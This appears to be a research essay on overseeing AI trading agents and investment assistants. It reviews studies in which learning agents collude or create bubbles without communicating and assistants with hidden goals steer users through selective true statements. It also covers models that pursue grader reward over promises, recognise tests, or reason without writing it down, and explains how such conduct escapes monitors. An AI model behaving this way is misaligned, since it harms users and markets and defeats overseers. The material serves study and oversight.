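The agents use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each agent keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action in each market situation. After each trade, the agent blends the result into its previous estimate. If it gives new results a weight of 10 percent, for example, an estimate of $100 followed by a payoff of $200 becomes $110. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes experiments, less often as training continues.

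The first study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023), is about collusion. The agents have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively on it, they reduce one another's profits, so a cartel would tell its members to trade less aggressively. The agents learned to do this without any agreement or communication.

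The agents colluded for different reasons at different noise levels. When the market had little random noise, aggressive trading by one agent pushed the price past a threshold and led the others to trade aggressively too, so holding back was more profitable in the long run. When there was a lot of noise, a few unlucky losses led the agents to abandon aggressive trading even though it might have been profitable. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial stupidity." At moderate noise levels, the agents did not collude.

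In the second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the agents can plan, meaning they can anticipate how a trade now will affect their opportunities later. The market has a few informed speculators, trend followers who buy when the price rises and sell when it falls, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have limited means. The speculators can profit by buying together until the trend followers join in, then selling to them.

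This is hard to coordinate. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if one stops cooperating early and no large bubble forms, the rest have little opportunity to punish it. Human traders would normally have to talk to each other to solve these problems, but the planning agents, again without communicating, solved them with rules based on price thresholds. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then unwound them, or did the reverse with a falling price.

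Goldstein's example begins with a real rise in the asset's value. The agents push the price well above the new value and then let it fall back, at the trend followers' expense. The simpler agents from the first study do not produce this price path, which suggests that planning matters.

An overseer might miss this pattern even with trajectory-level review. If each agent belonged to a different firm, one firm's records would show that its agent bought after good news and sold after the price had risen too far, as a skilled and honest speculator would. Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough. It isn't enough here because the scheme exists only in how the agents' trades fit together.

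### From simulations to real markets

Goldstein thinks these results carry over to real markets better than most laboratory findings do. He argues that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, whereas algorithms cannot detect that they are in one. This is true of a program that looks up payoffs in a table, but the same program can still learn something different in a real market because the market itself is different.

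*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) tests AI traders in a simulated market where returns are about as predictable as in real markets and prices respond to orders. The traders' behavior broadly resembled the best possible strategy, but they fell short of it when many of them traded together. Each trader's experiments added noise to the price, which made it harder for the others to learn which trades had worked. The study does not concern manipulation, but agents trying to learn a coordinated bubble in a crowded market would face the same noise.

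Human traders may also be harder to exploit than simulated trend followers. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) reports early theoretical work suggesting that people may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases because they can use information the algorithms don't have. People who repeatedly lose money by following trends can stop. A compliance department can also shut down an agent long before it has finished learning.

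The Bank of England has become more concerned about such agents over the past two years. Jonathan Hall is on its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) discussed how trading firms' use of AI might become such a threat. According to Global Trading's news report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned of "deep trading agents" that might collude without detection, and he expected heads of trading to answer for them. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

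By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a similar warning from the whole committee that month, about agents at different institutions that respond to similar information or interact with each other.

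Much of this concern is about herding, which is different from manipulation. If a hundred agents sell on the same news, they may crash a price without any of them profiting. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's own simulations of AI trading were also to focus on herding. An overseer who measured only the effect on prices could easily confuse herding with manipulation, so these simulations may not reveal whether agents learn to push prices for gain.

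It is also hard to say how many learning agents already trade with real money. Ordinary algorithms have traded for years, but they follow instructions people wrote. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as widespread in industry and research, both for trading and for executing large orders. Goldstein says no data are available on which market participants use which algorithms, so he and his colleagues rely on simulations.

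The kind of agent matters as much as the number. A program whose only job is to buy a fixed number of shares as cheaply as possible generally earns more reward when the price stays low while it buys, so it has a reason not to push up the closing price. An agent rewarded for the firm's total wealth, including its options, has the opposite incentive whenever a higher close makes those options more valuable. Two firms could therefore both report that they use reinforcement learning to trade, even though only one runs much risk of its agent learning to manipulate the price.

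Records like those from Tokyo identify the account behind every order, but they would not show an overseer which accounts use learning agents or what reward those agents received. The firm running an agent knows both. It can also run the agent in a simulator with the linked position and without it, and see whether the purchases before the close disappear without it. But the simulated price has to respond to the agent's orders, and simulating that response accurately is much harder than replaying last year's prices.

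## Do assistants steer users through acceptable replies?

The best evidence on assistants that talk to people comes from experiments with real users rather than simulations. In a single sitting, an assistant with a hidden goal can persuade many people, even when few of its replies contain a recognizable manipulative tactic. There is much less evidence that assistants can steer people slowly over weeks. An eight-week experiment found only a tiny effect, but it concerned a subject that users rarely brought up, whereas the fund company's client talks to her assistant about investing every time.

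### How true sentences steer

*JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort accurate facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on older research into how people mislead each other without lying. Speakers can mislead through their choice of which facts to mention and which to stress. They can also choose between equivalent descriptions that lead to different judgments, and the order of their arguments affects which ones seem important. Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to create a false impression.

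The investment assistant can do all of this. When the client asks why her fund fell, it tells her that actively managed funds sometimes fall less, and leaves out that they sometimes fall more. When she asks about fees, it can tell her that the company's fund costs 1 percentage point a year more, or that this difference might leave her about $27,700 worse off after twenty years. Both answers are accurate, but the second is much more likely to put her off the fund. It can also mention the fee first and then spend three paragraphs on market falls, so that she is thinking about falls when she finishes reading.

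Steering by repetition takes more than one session. Suppose the assistant mentions the spring fall in eight of the twelve sessions and fees in only one. Each mention may be a reasonable answer to that day's question. The slant is in how often each topic comes up, which nobody can see by reading a single reply.

An assistant can also steer by what it asks. "How did you feel when your fund fell?" and "When will you need this money?" are both questions a good adviser might ask, but the answers may point to different funds. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. In 40 cases, a language model picked a product after an assistant had questioned the shopper. When the questions were neutral, the model picked the sponsored product 16 times, and each time it was the best choice for that shopper. When the questions favored the sponsor, the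 model picked the sponsored product 28 times, and all 12 extra choices left the shopper worse off. Every choice stayed within the shopper's budget, so a budget check would have passed them all.

Trust can build up without any change in what the assistant writes. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a survey, and a third group's had neither. Over time, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, considered it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. The daily changes were small. Closeness, for example, averaged a little over 4 on the researchers' scale and rose by about 0.15 a day. Still, a remark about market falls may influence the client more in her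 eleventh session than in her first.

Memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, and after the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the plain one. But the amount people revealed about themselves grew faster when the chatbot remembered them. That finding was exploratory, but it matters for the investment assistant, which can save each detail the client reveals and bring it up later. None of these chatbots was trying to steer anyone, so the experiment shows how an assistant might gain influence but not what happens when the assistant uses that influence.

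### Process harm and outcome harm

Google DeepMind's March 2026 study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to get around a person's reasoning, whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. The researchers measured process harm by counting replies that contained any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. Because harming participants would be unethical, they used changes in belief and behavior as a proxy for outcome harm.

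Nine experiments with 10,101 people covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the finance experiments, people in the UK and the US divided a hypothetical 1,000 pounds or dollars between a fund of the world's 500 largest companies and a riskier fund of new technology companies. About a third of them then read cards that favored one of the funds. The rest had at least five exchanges about the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. The model had instructions to use manipulative cues with half of these people, while for the other half it had instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone. Everyone then divided the money again.

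| Subject | Read one-sided cards | Model had a hidden goal only | Model also told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

*Share of people who switched to the promoted side, among those who had started on the other side.*

The model with only a hidden goal most resembles the investment assistant. In finance, it persuaded 62 percent of the people who had preferred the other fund, though it had instructions not to deceive them. People could also keep a small bonus or invest it in the strategy they had chosen. After talking to this model, 60 percent invested some of it, compared with 52 percent of those who had read the cards.

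The cues predicted the outcomes poorly. The researchers counted them only in the public policy experiments, where they appeared in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8 percent of replies from the other, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and blaming an out-group with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Telling the model to use cues did make it more persuasive in the health experiments, but how many it used there is unknown.

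In the policy experiments, an overseer who blocked every reply containing a cue would have removed fewer than one in ten of the quieter version's replies, and might have left most of its influence intact. The eight cues don't include selection, order or repetition, so the investment assistant could go through all twelve sessions without a single reply containing a cue.

The researchers suggest a more innocent explanation for the finance result. People who can ask questions may engage more deeply with the details than people who read cards, so learning may explain some of the gap between 35 and 62 percent. But the model was arguing for one side, and the experiment can't separate people who found its reasons good from people whose reasoning it bypassed. King (2026), writing for DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, also cautions that behavior in a controlled study does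 not necessarily predict behavior outside it.

### Manipulative replies are hard to recognize

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an October 2026 study, 488 people asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. For about half of the participants, the interface labeled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the agent's objective might be. Over seven to ten messages, people without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with them.

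This is weaker evidence for labeling replies one at a time than it looks, because the labels came from the agent itself. Before writing each reply, the agent had to commit to any tactic and hidden incentive it was going to use, and the interface displayed that plan. The researchers had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa scores between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more often than chance, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11. DeepMind had a similar problem with its automated judge, which was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but matched human raters on only 57 percent of deliberately difficult ones.

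An overseer who can read only the replies may therefore be unable to provide the protection that worked well in this experiment. Even people who saw the labels seldom confronted the agent. About 41 percent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged its motives. One user who did so objected to the conversation as a whole: "it feels like you are steering me to only that option."

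### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In these experiments, people set out to discuss the subject on which the AI had a goal. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an assistant that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and let registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

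The first group kept using the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) when the subject came up naturally, but no more than once per session. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

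The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert version shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Chance alone could explain the 1-point shift, although the covert effect across all three questions was just large enough to be statistically significant.

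The covert effect was so small partly because the chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who received such an argument. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation.

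The arguments were also short. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions shifted no further.

Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours and 0.059 among those who had done so in the previous week. This difference fits an effect that fades, but it is only suggestive because these people selected themselves.

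A smaller experiment in the same paper may be more relevant to the investment client. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a more positive view of it to some and a balanced view to the others. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Like these participants, the client is already discussing the subject on which her assistant is slanted, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for it to come up.

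Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion also makes a company lose some goodwill. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A fund company may lose less goodwill, because its clients presumably expect its chatbot to talk about its funds.

The experiment does not cover purchases. A person who states an opinion about basic income risks nothing and can change it the next day, but the client only has to change her mind once to move her savings, and she may not review the decision for years. The experiment also did not test whether people came to depend on the chatbot. The five-day study of relationship advice gives some reason to worry about this, because participants ended up more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

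A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable users. If one participant in thirty had moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else had moved, the average would have been about 0.033 standard deviations, almost exactly what the researchers found. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened. Participants who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved somewhat more than those who did not, but the difference could have been due to chance. Still, an overseer worried about a client already upset by a market fall cannot take reassurance from the average.

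### Simulated users are not a substitute

Experiments like this are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model to play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a user who needs help choosing a product or planning a career. An instruction hidden from the user set each assistant's main objective. After four turns, an AI judge scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. The researchers also rated how well the user had resisted, from 0 (complete capitulation) to 1 (fully independent judgment).

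Users resisted less when the assistant was scored as more manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.89. This seems to contradict DeepMind's finding that cues were a poor guide to outcomes, but here GPT-4o played the user and another copy of GPT-4o judged the conversations. A judge that has read the whole conversation may score an assistant as more manipulative because the user gave in. The correlation is also based on 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averages often correlate much more strongly than individual conversations do.

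CogManip is more informative about the assistants. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found an assistant flatly denying a fact or insisting on a false claim, and invented information scored below 1 out of 10 on average. Sycophantic feedback and covert strategic tactics scored above 3. The judge could also read the assistants' private reasoning, so the scores may not reflect the replies alone, but they fit the idea that a model under pressure to reach a goal will often use subtler tactics than lying.

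Assistants may behave differently when the user is simulated. DeepMind repeated its policy conversations with simulated users, and the share of replies containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent for the model told to use them, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent for the other. Simulated users' beliefs can also shift by different amounts than real people's. In one comparison from *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), real people's beliefs shifted by similar amounts, 0.43 and 0.36, under two wordings of the same topic. When Claude Opus 4.6 played those people, the shifts were 0.50 under one wording and 0.13 under the other. An overseer could reasonably use simulated users to find out what an assistant tries, but not to estimate how many clients it would persuade.

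### What happens in real conversations

In the observational study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million real Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 by what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with distorted beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the assistant.

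About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 percent of those about software.

Claude distorted users' beliefs much more often by agreeing too readily with what they already believed than by making things up, which it rarely did. For example, a user would suggest that a colleague was spying on them, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build a larger theory on that confirmation. Most of these conversations escalated. A reply that agrees with a plausible suspicion might look acceptable by itself, but some replies in the worst conversations were clearly unacceptable.

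In about 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent, that the user had taken an action that did not fit their values. Users who took such actions often regretted it, especially after sending a personal message that Claude had written. Most who adopted a distorted belief kept believing it. Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential positively more often than other conversations, which matters if developers train on user approval.

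These conversations don't show that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. Often the user set the direction and Claude followed. The researchers also had to judge each conversation separately to protect users' privacy, so they could not track anyone across sessions. The investment client would have appeared in their data as twelve unconnected conversations, most or all of them accurate.

### What would the client have done anyway?

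An overseer needs a baseline because people change their minds anyway, and two of these experiments provide only part of one. In the five-day study, people grew closer to the chatbot whether or not it remembered them. Without the no-memory group, the researchers might have attributed that closeness to memory. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. In the *DISARM* experiment, everyone talked to a manipulative agent, so the 12-point difference measures the labels' effect. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 15.3-point shift an honest adviser would also have caused.

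Users also choose what to ask. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the positive test strategy, in which people look for cases that would fit their current belief instead of cases that would refute it. A client who is worried about falls will ask about them, get accurate answers, and perhaps become more worried, even if the assistant has no slant. An overseer who compared clients who asked about falls with clients who never did would blame the assistant for a difference that came from the clients.

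Random assignment solves this problem. Velez and colleagues compared everybody assigned to the covert chatbot, including the 40 percent who never saw a covert argument, with everybody who was not. A fund company testing its assistant with and without the stored notes would have to assign clients at random from the start, because after twelve sessions their histories would already differ.

The client may be happy with even a well-measured change, and if she likes her new fund, it seems presumptuous to tell her that she was manipulated. But her satisfaction alone is weak evidence that she wasn't, because most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs also stood by them. It is stronger evidence if she knows what the assistant was doing.

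*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a test of this using purchases. Participants chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot, without knowing that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. In one version, the chatbot had instructions to talk them into a sponsored book. The researchers then revealed the sponsorship and let everyone choose again. Sticking with the same book after learning this is a stronger endorsement of the choice than sticking with it without ever finding out.

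When the researchers told the *DISARM* participants the agent's real objective, their opinion of its advice fell, and on most questions it fell further among people who had not seen the labels. They were right to think less of the advice, because all of it served a harmful objective. The client's case is less clear. If she learned about the note and the higher fee, she might leave the fund out of anger at the company, even if it suited her. Or she might stay and explain that she can't bear another fall like the one in the spring. She could always have had that preference, or it could have grown over twelve sessions of being reminded of that fall.

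## What would count as intent in an AI system?

If the client found out about the note and the higher fee, she would probably ask whether anyone had meant to steer her. That could be the developer who set the assistant's objective, the operator who deployed it (here the fund company), or the assistant itself. An intent test works much as usual if a developer or an employee meant to steer her. It is harder to apply if no human did, because the overseer has to decide whether software can intend anything.

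### Steering that nobody planned

Suppose a software vendor built the trading agent and rewards it for growth in the customer's total wealth, since that is what customers want. The investment firm's options desk buys the option as an ordinary bet on the stock. A few weeks later, an operations manager connects all the firm's accounts to the agent so its profit figures will be complete. The agent can now earn more reward by raising the closing price, and it learns to do so. The vendor knew nothing about the option, the options desk never thought about the agent, and the manager was fixing a reporting problem.

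An assistant could start steering people in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn to manipulate by imitating human writing, and that training on approval, clicks or viewing time can reward manipulation nobody asked for. If the fund company trained its assistant to keep clients from leaving, the training might reward talk of market falls even if no employee had considered the idea.

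*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains why criminal law struggles with programs that learn criminal conduct by themselves. Someone who builds a program to commit a crime is guilty, just as if they had used any other tool. But if the program learned the conduct by itself, its owner may have had no criminal purpose. The owner can't be an accessory either, because an accessory needs somebody else to have committed the crime, and under the law, software can't commit one. In some cases there may be no offense at all. An order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it, so a prosecutor may be unable to prove spoofing if the only trader is a program without intent.

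One court looked for intent in the programmer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton discusses, a trading firm had given its program a fallback price to use if it ever had no market data. Nine months later, a software fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut off that data, and the program traded at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine canceled the trades, arguing that the traders on the other side had made an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal reasoned that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it considered what the programmer knew when writing it. Quoine lost because it couldn't show that the programmer knew anyone who accepted the price would be doing so by mistake. If an overseer asked what the programmer knew about a program that learns, the answer would often be unhelpful, as with the vendor's programmer,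 who knew only that the trading agent would try to make money.

People can also be at fault without intending the result. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have adapted, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk." A firm might be reckless in this sense if it connects a learning agent to an option after reading that such agents have learned to exploit linked positions. But to say which risk the firm disregarded, an overseer has to describe what the agent was doing, and a description such as "buying shares in order to raise the close" already includes a claim about the agent's purpose.

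### If the outcome were guaranteed

In the main formal accounts of intention in AI, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome by other means would remove its reason for the action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car but does not intend that, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

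Suppose the trading agent buys 50,000 shares in its sixty purchases. The firm pays $12,500 more than the shares are worth, and the purchases add $100,000 to the option's payout.

| | Firm's gain if the agent buys | Firm's gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal market | $87,500 | $0 |
| The higher close is guaranteed either way | $87,500 | $100,000 |
| The option no longer depends on the close | −$12,500 | $0 |

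In a normal market, the agent does best by buying. If the higher close is guaranteed, it does better by not buying, so it intends to raise the close. Ward and colleagues express this as a condition on the agent's expected utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. Let a be the action it took, a′ an alternative, and O the outcome. The agent intends O if

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with O guaranteed,

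which here is $87,500 ≤ $100,000. For a pension fund, suppose the same purchase is worth $40,000 to its members and also costs $12,500. It gains $27,500 by buying and nothing by waiting, whether or not the higher close is guaranteed. The fund foresees that the price will rise but does not intend it.

This simple condition fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were certain to die anyway, and vice versa, so the simple condition implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to plant the bomb if all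 of them were guaranteed, and count every outcome in that set as intended. Ward and colleagues do the same.

With this correction, the formal accounts are stricter than the but-for test in *Phillips*. A trader who has an honest reason and a manipulative one, each sufficient alone, is in the same position as Louis, so under these accounts she intends to raise the price. Under the but-for test her trades are lawful, because she would have made them for the honest reason alone. An overseer who wants to follow the legal rule should therefore leave the correction out.

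The answer also depends on which alternative the overseer compares the action with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. For the trading agent, the most useful alternative is buying the same 50,000 shares over the whole day. The firm would own the shares either way, so the comparison isolates the agent's reason for waiting until the last half hour.

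Ashton's definition of direct intent starts from criminal law. The agent must have had a choice, been able to observe the result, foreseen that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. Ashton counts an agent as aiming at a result if it explicitly sought the result or had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. The second condition is too broad for markets. The pension fund could have bought more slowly, so it would count as intending the higher price.

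Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that an agent is almost certain its plan will cause. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds such side effects to the accounts based on guaranteed outcomes. Counting them as intended seems right for the bomber, and perhaps for an assistant whose advice is almost certain to injure someone. But nearly every large buyer in a market knows that its orders will move the price, so a test that included oblique intent would classify the pension fund as a manipulator too.

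### Removing the link

Ward and colleagues also propose a test that does not require knowing an agent's beliefs or goals. The overseer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent's behavior changes. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers had rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running right, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did go to the coin. An overseer therefore can't infer a system's purpose from its reward formula.

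Guaranteeing a closing price is hard, but removing the linked option has a similar effect. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its action affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. The agent's action can't affect a guaranteed price, and without the option, the price doesn't affect the agent's utility.

Suppose the firm runs its agent through 200 simulated trading days with the option, then repeats the same days without it. In the last half hour, the agent buys an average of 50,000 shares with the option and 2,000 without it. The share of the buying that depends on the link is

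(50,000 − 2,000) / 50,000 = 96 percent.

This experiment applies the but-for test. The firm should also record when and how the agent buys, because the option could change the timing of the purchases without changing the total. For example, without the option, the agent might buy the same 50,000 shares but spread them over the day.

For an assistant, the equivalent experiment is to change which product pays commission. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* switches the sponsorship between two products and keeps the products and the shopper the same. No choices changed when the instructions only mentioned that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product. The assistant steered shoppers only when explicitly instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The purpose therefore came from whoever wrote the instructions, so a fund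 company should check its own instructions before looking for intent in the model.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on a major AI company's model. It studied whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and further trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

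| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In the later snapshot, whether the model kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. Researchers could use the same method to vary what a fund company's assistant believes about commissions without mentioning them in the conversation.

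Experiments like these also help to separate purpose from malfunction, because a simple error should not appear or disappear depending on whether the system has a particular option or commission. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may have been pursuing another goal, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, describes telling these apart as perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting its data, and its researchers told their AI classifier to assume ordinary error when unsure.

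### Why the buying might stop for another reason

Removing the option also changes the firm's risk. A bank that hedges an option it has sold, as Morgan Stanley did against Phillips, has no reason to hedge once the option is gone, so the experiment would eliminate innocent hedging too. A better version keeps the option but bases its payout on what the closing price would have been in the simulated market without the agent's orders. The payout still rises and falls with the market, so the agent still has a reason to hedge, but it gains nothing from moving the closing price.

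The change can also have effects of its own. In Højmark and colleagues' earlier snapshot, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than it had before reading any. They suspect the documents simply drew attention to honesty, so they compare two opposite beliefs with each other instead of comparing one belief with the untouched model. The trading firm could likewise give the agent an option that pays more for a higher close in one set of runs and for a lower close in the other. If the agent buys in the first set and sells in the second, the mere presence of an option can't explain the difference.

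Even a small change in wording can affect how a language model responds. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. It may have refused because the added sentence revealed what the text was about, not because it had intended to teach the user and no longer needed to. In a test with a control, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana." It stopped hinting once the user had said it, but kept hinting if the user said "apple." An overseer testing the effect of commissions could likewise change an irrelevant detail and check that the advice stays the same.

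A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which models treated a stated grader preference as a trap and did what they thought an evaluator wanted to see. Partly for this reason, the researchers used training documents to tell the model about the grader instead of putting the information in its instructions.

Negative results can also mislead. A firm with two options on the same stock might remove one and see no change because the other is enough to motivate the buying, so it should remove both. A finished program may also be unable to adapt. If training produced a fixed list of orders, like the winning list in Mizuta's experiment, the program would place the same orders whatever the firm held. To find out whether the option had shaped the list, the firm would have to train a new agent without that option. Strictly, a program that never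 adapts has no intent under Ward and colleagues' behavioral test, but it would be odd to excuse the firm when the option had still shaped the program's orders during training.

Many results will be less clear than 96 percent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes a procedure for judging after an event whether a system's behavior was intentional. An intention score above an upper threshold is evidence that it was, and a score below a lower threshold is evidence that it was not. If the score falls between the two, the result is inconclusive, and the overseer generates and scores more scenarios close to the original. The trading firm could rerun days with slightly different volumes or news until the pattern became clearer.

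A thermostat would pass the same test, because it turns the heating off if something else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioral definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. The 96 percent figure shows that the agent made the purchases because of the option. It doesn't show that the closing price was artificial, that the vendor or the firm wanted this to happen, or that the agent understood the purchases were wrong, whereas Phillips's jury had to find that he knew he was breaking the law.

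The experiment does change what the firm knows. Once managers have seen the result, they can't keep running the agent and claim ignorance. Refusing to run the experiment may not protect them either, since Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly base blame on what a person should have believed. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug he thinks is safe because he never read its warnings. He is to blame even though he did not intend to harm the patient.

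### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If a trading agent wrote "buy now to lift the close" before each order, it would leave the same kind of evidence as Phillips did. But the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence about intent. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of two o3 snapshots, the model wrote about its grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so it took at least some of those actions without writing about the grader.

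Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. This is one reason Lindsey's team wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Another is that investigations of bad behavior often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

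*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool for this, which translates a language model's internal activity into text. The tool consists of two copies of a model trained together. The first takes a list of numbers representing the model's internal state and describes it in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The same method could help an overseer judge whether an agent had recognized that the link-removal experiment was a test.

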